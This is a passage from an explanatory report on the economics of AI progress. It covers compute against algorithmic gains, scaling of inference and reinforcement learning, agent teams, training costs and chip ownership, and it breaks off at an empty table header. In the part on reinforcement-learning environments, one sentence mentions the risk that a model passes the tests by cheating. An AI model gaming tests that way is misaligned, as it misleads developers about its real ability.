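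The formula uses log-odds, which for a score *y* are ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, which would raise a 50% score to 69%. Shared progress over the period added 0.69, the same gain as multiplying the compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

The team then compared the best model from the start of the period with the best from the end, and did the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15% after a correction for guessing:

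| | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest models above 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | about 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Effect of compute on log-odds | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of the developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect particular to the model | −1.3 | about 0 |

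Compute alone could account for the whole improvement in the best models. It explains an estimated 77% of Llama 2's performance, 88% of GPT-4.5's, and 80–90% for frontier models in general. Across all 809 models, though, compute explains only about a third of the differences in score.

Algorithms and data mattered much more for reaching the low score of 15%. The compute needed to reach it fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. They mention the calculation behind the second figure but do not describe it in detail.

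The frontier result depends heavily on two models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the team used an outside estimate. When they repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from such estimates, compute still explained most of the progress at the frontier. They also left out ten reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering. Including them made compute less dominant, but it was still the largest factor.

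### Why the two studies seem to disagree

At small scale, Gundlach's team found a gain of about 8 from everything they tested, while Mertens's team found gains of 50 and even 8,000 for small models. The two teams were measuring quite different things:

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of performance | Loss on web text | Score on exam questions |
| Training data | The same text for every model | Whatever each developer chose |
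| Fine-tuning and distillation | None | Often included |
| Compute of a "small" model | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP | About 10²¹ FLOP |
| Starting point | LSTM | Transformer |
| Period | 2012–2023 | 2022–2025 |

A small model in the second study used at least 10,000 times as much compute as one in the first. Both models in the second study's 50-fold comparison were also transformers, so the largest gain Gundlach's team found can't have contributed to that difference.

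Better data probably accounts for much of the difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, and switching the model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Switching both gave about a 15-fold gain, again far less than the 44-fold gain that multiplication predicts. Gundlach's team could not have measured the gain from data, because they trained every model on the same text.

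Part of the gain from data may come from choosing text that suits the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older web pages from 2019. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with everyday questions in English. The collections could have ranked differently on another test, such as programming.

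Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, also makes small models appear to need little training compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold fall, by cutting parts out of a much larger model and then training what was left to imitate it. The recorded compute covers only about 100 billion tokens of training at four billion parameters, and leaves out the compute Nvidia used to train the larger model. Epoch AI gives the older example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers who already have access to the teacher do save compute, but someone had to train the teacher first.

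Fine-tuning adds to this. Most of the 809 models are adapted versions of about 200 base models, and the team usually counted only the base model's compute. A group that fine-tunes a small model to answer exam questions well can therefore appear to have made a huge algorithmic advance.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, although he sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, especially in reinforcement learning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives another reason for caution about the headline rates. It argues that it is a coincidence that three estimates all have compute needs halving every six to eight months. One of the three measures the falling cost of running models rather than training them, and the post attributes most of that fall to distillation.

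The studies also seem to conflict at the frontier, where Mertens's team attributes nearly all progress to compute and Gundlach's team finds the largest gains from algorithms. They differ partly because of how gains are counted. Suppose a new design makes loss fall faster with compute, and a developer then uses a thousand times more compute. Both changes improve the model, but the formula used by Mertens's team has one slope for compute throughout, so the benefit of a steeper curve is counted as a gain from compute. The team checked whether the slope changed between 2022 and 2025 and found no significant difference, which makes sense, since nearly everyone was already using transformers. The earlier switch to transformers is part of the reason the extra compute was worth buying.

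Patel and Han make a similar point about engineering. Very large training runs tend to break down because memory runs out or the adjustments to the parameters grow out of control. Much of the research on model design has gone into preventing these failures. This research produces a small gain in a small experiment, but large runs would be impossible without it.

### Can small experiments find big improvements?

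If the biggest gains appear only at large scale, a developer without much compute may never notice them. Josephson (2025) therefore argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that having a lot of compute is an advantage in research as well as in training. The argument draws on tests that Josephson, Sanderson and colleagues ran on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements they expected to work at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5. The improvements they expected to need scale gave no benefit or made the model worse, though they did better at the larger of the two sizes tested.

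Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it came out in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so it didn't look very useful. It became important once models grew too large for the available memory.

The usual reply is that researchers found many of the major advances in tiny experiments, and the transformer supports this. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the original base model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, about one four-thousandth of the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach's team used. That model performed at least as well as a rival that needed 23 times as much compute. But a scale-dependent improvement, which gets better with size, can already be useful in a small model. In the LSTM comparison, for example, the transformer was already 7.9 times more efficient at around 10¹⁵ FLOP.

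Tom Davidson, whose objection Josephson discusses, adds that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments are now run at frontier scale. Josephson answers that a small experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of the best chips, which is more than most independent researchers can get. Both may be right. The transformer shows that a small team can discover something important, but not how many good ideas small teams have dropped because the first test looked bad.

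The history of Chinchilla shows why small experiments are hard to trust. Kaplan's team drew the wrong conclusion from small models, yet Pearce and Song later came close to the right one with only five very small networks. A university group could have gathered this evidence all along, but nobody knew which detail was causing the error.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, offer the most encouraging evidence for researchers with small budgets. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, then checked the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings:

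| Combinations of settings tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak forecasts |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models were much more sensitive to the choice of settings than large ones. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% with 134 million. Researchers who try only a few settings on a small model may therefore reject a good idea because they tuned it badly. Thorough tuning is practical with 4 million parameters. Each model trains in under an hour on one graphics chip, so 256 attempts take at most about 11 days.

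This also somewhat weakens the evidence from Gundlach's team. They tried eight learning rates at each model size and kept most other settings fixed, and their models were in the size range that Lourie and colleagues found hardest to tune. Their transformer exponent agrees well with other published work, but they had few published LSTM results to compare with their LSTM exponent.

Lourie's team used the method to settle whether a transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each block, a question that had taken the field years. They found that rescaling before each block works better as models grow. But they warn that small errors add up in forecasts of a much larger model's exact loss, and their largest test was still tiny by frontier standards. Small experiments seem more reliable for identifying the better of two designs than for estimating how much better it will be.

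Some ideas fail when developers scale them up. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Data filtering may be one of them. Forethought cites a paper claiming that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that keeping everything works best with enough compute. If so, part of the 12-fold gain from data that Patel and Han measured would disappear in a frontier model, as they themselves suspect.

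More compute can also make up for poor judgement. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. With today's budgets, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, so somebody would soon notice. A researcher with a small computer would see a much smaller advantage, and only after building and tuning the transformer carefully.

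### Who profits

Anyone could copy the transformer after Google's researchers published it in 2017, but developers with more compute gained more from it. The exponents that Gundlach's team measured imply that a developer with a thousand times as much compute as another gets about 15 times the gain from switching to the transformer. Merge sort also helps most with the longest lists, but an ordinary computer can sort those lists.

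*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the available algorithms, and suppose that capability is

min(*A*, *T*) · *T*.

Better algorithms then help only while *A* is smaller than *T*. A developer with a fixed budget eventually stops benefiting from new algorithms, however good they are, while a richer rival continues to benefit. In practice the limit is less strict, because some improvements work at any size, but those that Gundlach's team measured each gave less than a twofold gain.

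Small developers gain much more when they aim below the frontier. Reaching the standard of an early 2023 model became at least 50 times cheaper in two years for those who could build on existing models and data. But not all of the methods behind this were public, and developers' own methods contributed about as much as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. These advantages include better data and access to strong teacher models as well as secret algorithms. Within a single company, the most efficient models typically got about 40 times as much from their compute as the least efficient ones, so even rich companies can't reliably repeat their successes.

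Good engineering can also greatly reduce the computing time needed to train models near the frontier. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips for a Llama model that was no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and several of its methods work best in very large models. Even if the figure is right, training V3 would take about 320 years on one chip, so a university group could copy every published detail and still be unable to train it.

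## Does spending more each time a model is used also buy performance?

Spending more each time a model is used improves performance on many tasks, although each further gain usually takes several times more spending than the last. The scaling laws from Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams cover pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and into inference, which is running the trained model. Unlike training, inference costs money with every question.

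### Longer reasoning

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, however hard the question is, so it can do more work on a hard question only by writing more tokens. Reasoning models therefore write out intermediate steps, try different approaches and check the results before they answer. A 100-token answer that follows 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much compute as the answer alone.

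OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024 with a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses Toby Ord's reading of that chart, in which 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. That is 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, which can't continue because the maximum score is 100%.

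Returns can also diminish on a measure with no maximum. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ord that found sharply diminishing returns on this measure as spending on inference rose.

Some of the progress on benchmarks comes from this extra spending. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark scores with the prices users paid between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, scores improved only about half as fast with the cost of running the test held constant. Cost mattered much less for AIME and a test of software repairs. The team suggests that reinforcement learning had improved performance on those two tests without directly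 making the models more expensive to run.

### Many attempts

A user can also run the model many times and keep the best answer. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so at least one succeeds 64% of the time. This helps only if the user can tell which answer is right. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, but it can't check a business plan in the same way.

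Even a fairly good checker limits the gain from making more attempts. Suppose a model gets 5% of its attempts right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept about 500 right answers and 475 wrong ones. An accepted answer is right only about 51% of the time, and more attempts don't change that.

Problems also differ in difficulty. A model may average 5% on a benchmark because it solves a few problems easily and almost never solves the rest, and then extra attempts help less. Fogelson and colleagues give a formula that often fits the results. If *k* is the number of attempts, the share of problems solved at least once is about

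*e*^(*ak*^*b*),

where *a* and *b* are negative constants fitted to the data. The last column below uses *a* = −3.0 and *b* = −0.3, values chosen for illustration:

| Attempts per problem | Solved, if all problems are equally hard | Solved, if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% |
| 20 | 64% | 30% |
| 100 | 99% | 47% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 69% |

Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds 22 points in the last column and costs ten times as much. A buyer who knows only the average success rate could badly overestimate what those attempts will achieve.

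### Training a model to use the effort

Extra reasoning helps little if a model loses track after a page. Reinforcement learning makes extra reasoning more useful. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance rises with this kind of training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct attempts followed an S-curve:

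*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, *C* is the compute spent on it and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has achieved half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, the model has achieved 75% of the gain at three times *M*, 90% at nine times and 99% at 99 times. Late in training, the remaining gap to *A* shrinks as a power law, much as excess loss does in pre-training.

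The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted how the model would do up to 100,000. The estimated ceiling was 61% for their best recipe, but it depended on the method. The program that wrote the answers and the program that adjusted the parameters rounded numbers slightly differently, and using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular changes got the model to its ceiling sooner but hardly changed the ceiling itself.

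Doubling the compute is a modest test of a forecast, and a ceiling is less certain than the fit suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the scores of a 14-billion-parameter model, plotted against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted well over the range tested, but only the S-curve has a ceiling.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In the o1 chart, using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from using 100 times as much inference compute. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, that the chart has few points, and that methods have improved since. In tests by Khatri's team, their recipe gained more than twice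 as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older standard method did. The 10,000 figure is therefore a weak guide to the returns developers get today.

Ord also points out that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs, so running them costs more too. But a developer with many customers can sometimes spend more on training to save on inference. If an extra $10 million of training made each answer one cent cheaper, it would pay for itself after a billion answers. A company with a billion users could reach that number within days, while a small company might never reach it.

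Finding a good recipe is expensive as well. Khatri's team used more than 400,000 chip-hours in total, and up to 16,000 to test a single design choice. If a chip cost $3 an hour to rent, the whole project would cost more than $1.2 million and a single test up to $48,000. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. Researchers may be able to spot this early by fitting the curve, but the fits left out roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours of each run, when progress was too irregular.

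### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code or searching documents, and then decide what to do next. Several agents can divide a job, compare results and build on each other's work.

Using a team of agents works best when the job divides easily. Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), compared single agents with teams in 180 configurations. Teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

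The most striking result from a large team of agents is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), different groups of agents worked on different versions of the problem, including two that required proving that the flow stays smooth and two that required proving the opposite. From time to time, OpenAI's coding tool Codex collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to others.

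Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly the length of a million novels.

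OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across every problem they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, but OpenAI used a stronger internal model and has not published that model's running cost.

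The run shows that spending millions of dollars on one problem can be worthwhile, but we can't tell from it how success depends on the number of agents, because OpenAI has not reported what happened with 1,000 agents. OpenAI also switched to a better-trained version of its model during the work, so the success can't be attributed to the extra agents alone.

### Cheaper answers and bigger bills

The price of a given level of ability is falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost has fallen by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. Gundlach's team found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year over a shorter period. The team attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, broadly defined, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition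 between sellers.

Several kinds of improvement have made models more efficient to use. In DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, for example, only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are used for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) counts this as an 18-fold saving in compute. Newer models also reason more briefly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on a set of advanced mathematics problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach the same score with 5 million. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

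The most that people can usefully spend has risen at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day in mid-August, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers.

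| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per question of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond | $0.30 with o3 (January 2025) | $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna (mid-2026) |
| AI used per day by the median OpenAI researcher | More than $600 (August 2026) | $2,400 (October 2026) |

The prices in the top row come from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The trends in the two rows are compatible because cheaper and better agents can take on work that nobody would have given to a model before.

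In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. They completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though some of that improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. The running time doesn't show how good the work was, and some researchers complained about the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop". In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep access to frontier agents.

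Spending can't keep growing at the recent rate. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured the growth in use at list prices. If the median researcher's use kept doubling every month for another year, it would reach about $10 million a day.

Ord sees the cost of inference as a lasting burden on AI progress. Epoch AI replies that high costs are temporary for any particular task. If a job costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it, the price might fall to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. Epoch AI warns that this decline may slow, since very small models may never be able to do complicated work, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice. If Roodman's 13-fold rate did apply to research mathematics, a $6.5 million proof would cost about $38,000 two years later, which many universities could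 afford, but by then someone else would have published it.

### Buying better algorithms

Better algorithms for ordinary software used to come mainly from people's ideas, but developers can now use compute to search for some of them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with a method loosely based on natural selection. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it automatically. The language models suggest changes to the code, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve is another way of making many attempts and selecting the best, but its later attempts build on earlier successes.

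AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The usual way takes 64, and applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The new method can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, so the saving over Strassen's method grows from 2% of the multiplications to about 12% for matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and a faster routine that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

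The gains still depend on how much room for improvement the problem leaves. Sorting by comparison was already close to its theoretical limit when AlphaDev, an earlier DeepMind system, found faster sorting routines in 2023. They were up to 70% faster for lists of about five items but only 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

Searches of this kind can succeed with few attempts or a small budget. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, beat the best known solution to a circle-packing puzzle in 2025 after trying only 150 programs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a system that keeps training an open-weight model during the search. The system set records on several problems for a few hundred dollars each.

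These problems suit small budgets because a computer can score each attempt quickly. Scoring a new way to train language models requires training one, sometimes a large one. When OpenAI sampled main ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, its researchers credited them to people, but they said Codex helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI expects compute to limit its research more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

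The contrast between ordinary software and deep learning is now less sharp, because people can spend money to search for a better algorithm. Once someone publishes the result, anyone can still use it without paying for the search again, though a 0.7% saving saves Google a lot of money and someone with one computer almost nothing.

### What a small budget can rent

At GPT-5.6 Luna's price, a university group with $100,000 could get answers to about 250 million science questions, but the same money would pay for only 42 days of AI use by one researcher at the OpenAI median. Over 250 working days, that researcher would use $600,000 worth. The heaviest users have bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

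Spending more on each use favours small developers when a task needs only a modest amount of a strong model's time, because they can rent that time without paying to train the model or buying any chips. One engineer can direct agents through a large software rewrite. When a task benefits from thousands of attempts or weeks of work by many agents, organisations with large budgets have the advantage, especially if they own data centres. OpenAI, for example, can run its models at cost, while its customers pay list prices.

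Companies don't sell access to some of the best models. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was not available to the public, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes. In *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink argues that early access to models and large inference budgets could reinforce each other, since a company can use its newest model to help build the next one. A rival that has to wait for the public release starts that work later, even if it can afford the same number of agents.

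## What does it cost to reach the frontier, and who owns the computing power?

Staying at the frontier now costs a developer tens of billions of dollars a year in compute alone. Only a small part pays for the training run that produces a finished model. The rest goes to experiments, unreleased models and serving customers. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use.

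### From FLOP to dollars

Anyone who knows how much compute a training run takes can estimate what it would cost to rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

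Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Suppose a developer with $1 million rents such chips at $2 an hour and runs them at 35% of their peak. The money buys 500,000 chip-hours, or 1.8 billion seconds of work by one chip. At 3.46 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Other budgets buy compute in proportion:

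| Budget | Chip-hours | Training compute | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50,000 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 23 |
| $1 million | 500,000 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 230 |
| $10 million | 5 million | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,300 |
| $100 million | 50 million | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 23,000 |
| $1 billion | 500 million | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 230,000 |

At the same prices, a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP costs about $1,600, and the Chinchilla formula gives it an excess loss of 0.60. Reducing the excess loss to 0.30 costs about $160,000, and reducing it to 0.14 costs $16 million. The next halving would cost $1.6 billion.

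These figures are rough. Denain and Wu allow for a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Within those ranges, $1 million buys between 1.8 × 10²³ and 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, because much of the time goes to generating answers one token at a time. At 10% utilisation, $1 million would buy less than a third as much compute as in the example.

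Chip rental prices also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the price of a chip-hour rose from $2 to $2.60, the million dollars would buy 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

### The price of a frontier run

Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting electricity and wear on the chips rather than rental prices. At that rate, costs rise tenfold in a little over two and a half years, and they expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2027.

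Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on final training runs, including the one for GPT-4.5. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, that would buy about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate covers all the models OpenAI released from that year's work, so each model's final run cost less than $500 million.

Frontier developers publish little about their newest models, so a figure for 2026 has to be estimated. If OpenAI's $500 million grew 2.4-fold a year, its final runs in 2026 would cost about $2.9 billion. An estimate based on the company's budget is similar. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and about half of its compute went to research and training in 2025. If half still does, and final runs still take a tenth of that half, they will cost about $2.5 billion. That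 would buy 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP on H100-class chips.

Both calculations start from the 2024 estimate, and either could be wrong by a factor of two or more. But based on them, it is quite likely that somebody has already trained a billion-dollar model.

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, faster than their cost, though Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. Better hardware explains part of the difference, since AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

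### Most research spending goes on finding out what works

Before a final run, a company tests ideas at various sizes, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Outsiders could estimate the cost of this work for only one company, OpenAI, until two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu compared the compute each company bought for research and development with the estimated cost of its final runs. The last row follows from the two above it:

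| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The three companies differ greatly in size, but all spent most of this money on something other than final runs. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long, carefully prepared run, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

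A company that can learn which ideas worked at the frontier should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its money on the final training run. MiniMax may have done this. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai also trails the frontier and divided its money much as OpenAI did, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

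The difference matters a great deal on a small budget. A group with $1 million that divided its money as OpenAI did would have about $100,000 for its final run, enough for a tenth of Chinchilla's compute. If it followed a published recipe, it could spend nearly all of its money on that run. Goldstein and Salib argue that anyone can now train a model as good as DeepSeek's V3 for around $5 million, because DeepSeek has already done the research. The 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. A developer would still need people who could make the recipe work, and the resulting model would only match one from 2024.

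### Staff, data and the rest of the bill

Salaries are usually the main cost of writing ordinary software. At the three AI companies in the next table, compute costs more than staff. Epoch AI took the Chinese figures from the companies' accounts and based Anthropic's on press reports, which didn't separate staff from other costs:

| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January to September 2025) | Z.ai (January to June 2025) |
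|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | | 27% | 15% |

Z.ai spent more than eleven times what it earned. A company can do this only while investors are willing to fund it, so access to capital matters for developers well below the frontier too.

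Training data used to be nearly free because developers collected it from the open web, but they now pay for some of it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of material. Developers build environments, which are sets of tasks whose results can be checked automatically. An environment might contain a broken program, the tools to repair it and tests that the repaired version must pass. Engineers or other specialists have to design the tasks and make sure that a model can't pass the tests by cheating. Goldstein and Salib consider the supply of good environments the main influence on progress today. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's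 leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. A small group can write good tasks in a subject its members know well, but it would struggle to cover as many subjects as a large company could.

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares on the stock market. In the first half of the year, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and earned $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending has been growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, both faster than the cost of final training runs, which has grown 2.4-fold a year.

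The third-quarter spending included compute for customers, so not all of it went toward making a better model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the spending contributed to an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute it had bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. The loss also included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

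### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024.

Google alone held about 5 million, or a quarter of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, chips that Google designs itself, while the other four had bought mostly from Nvidia.

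Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the four largest American owners. This figure excludes smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even 300,000 would add only about 1.5 percentage points to China's share.

Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Epoch AI counts those chips as theirs. Its estimates of what the five largest frontier developers used at the end of 2025 are:

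| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Plausible range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
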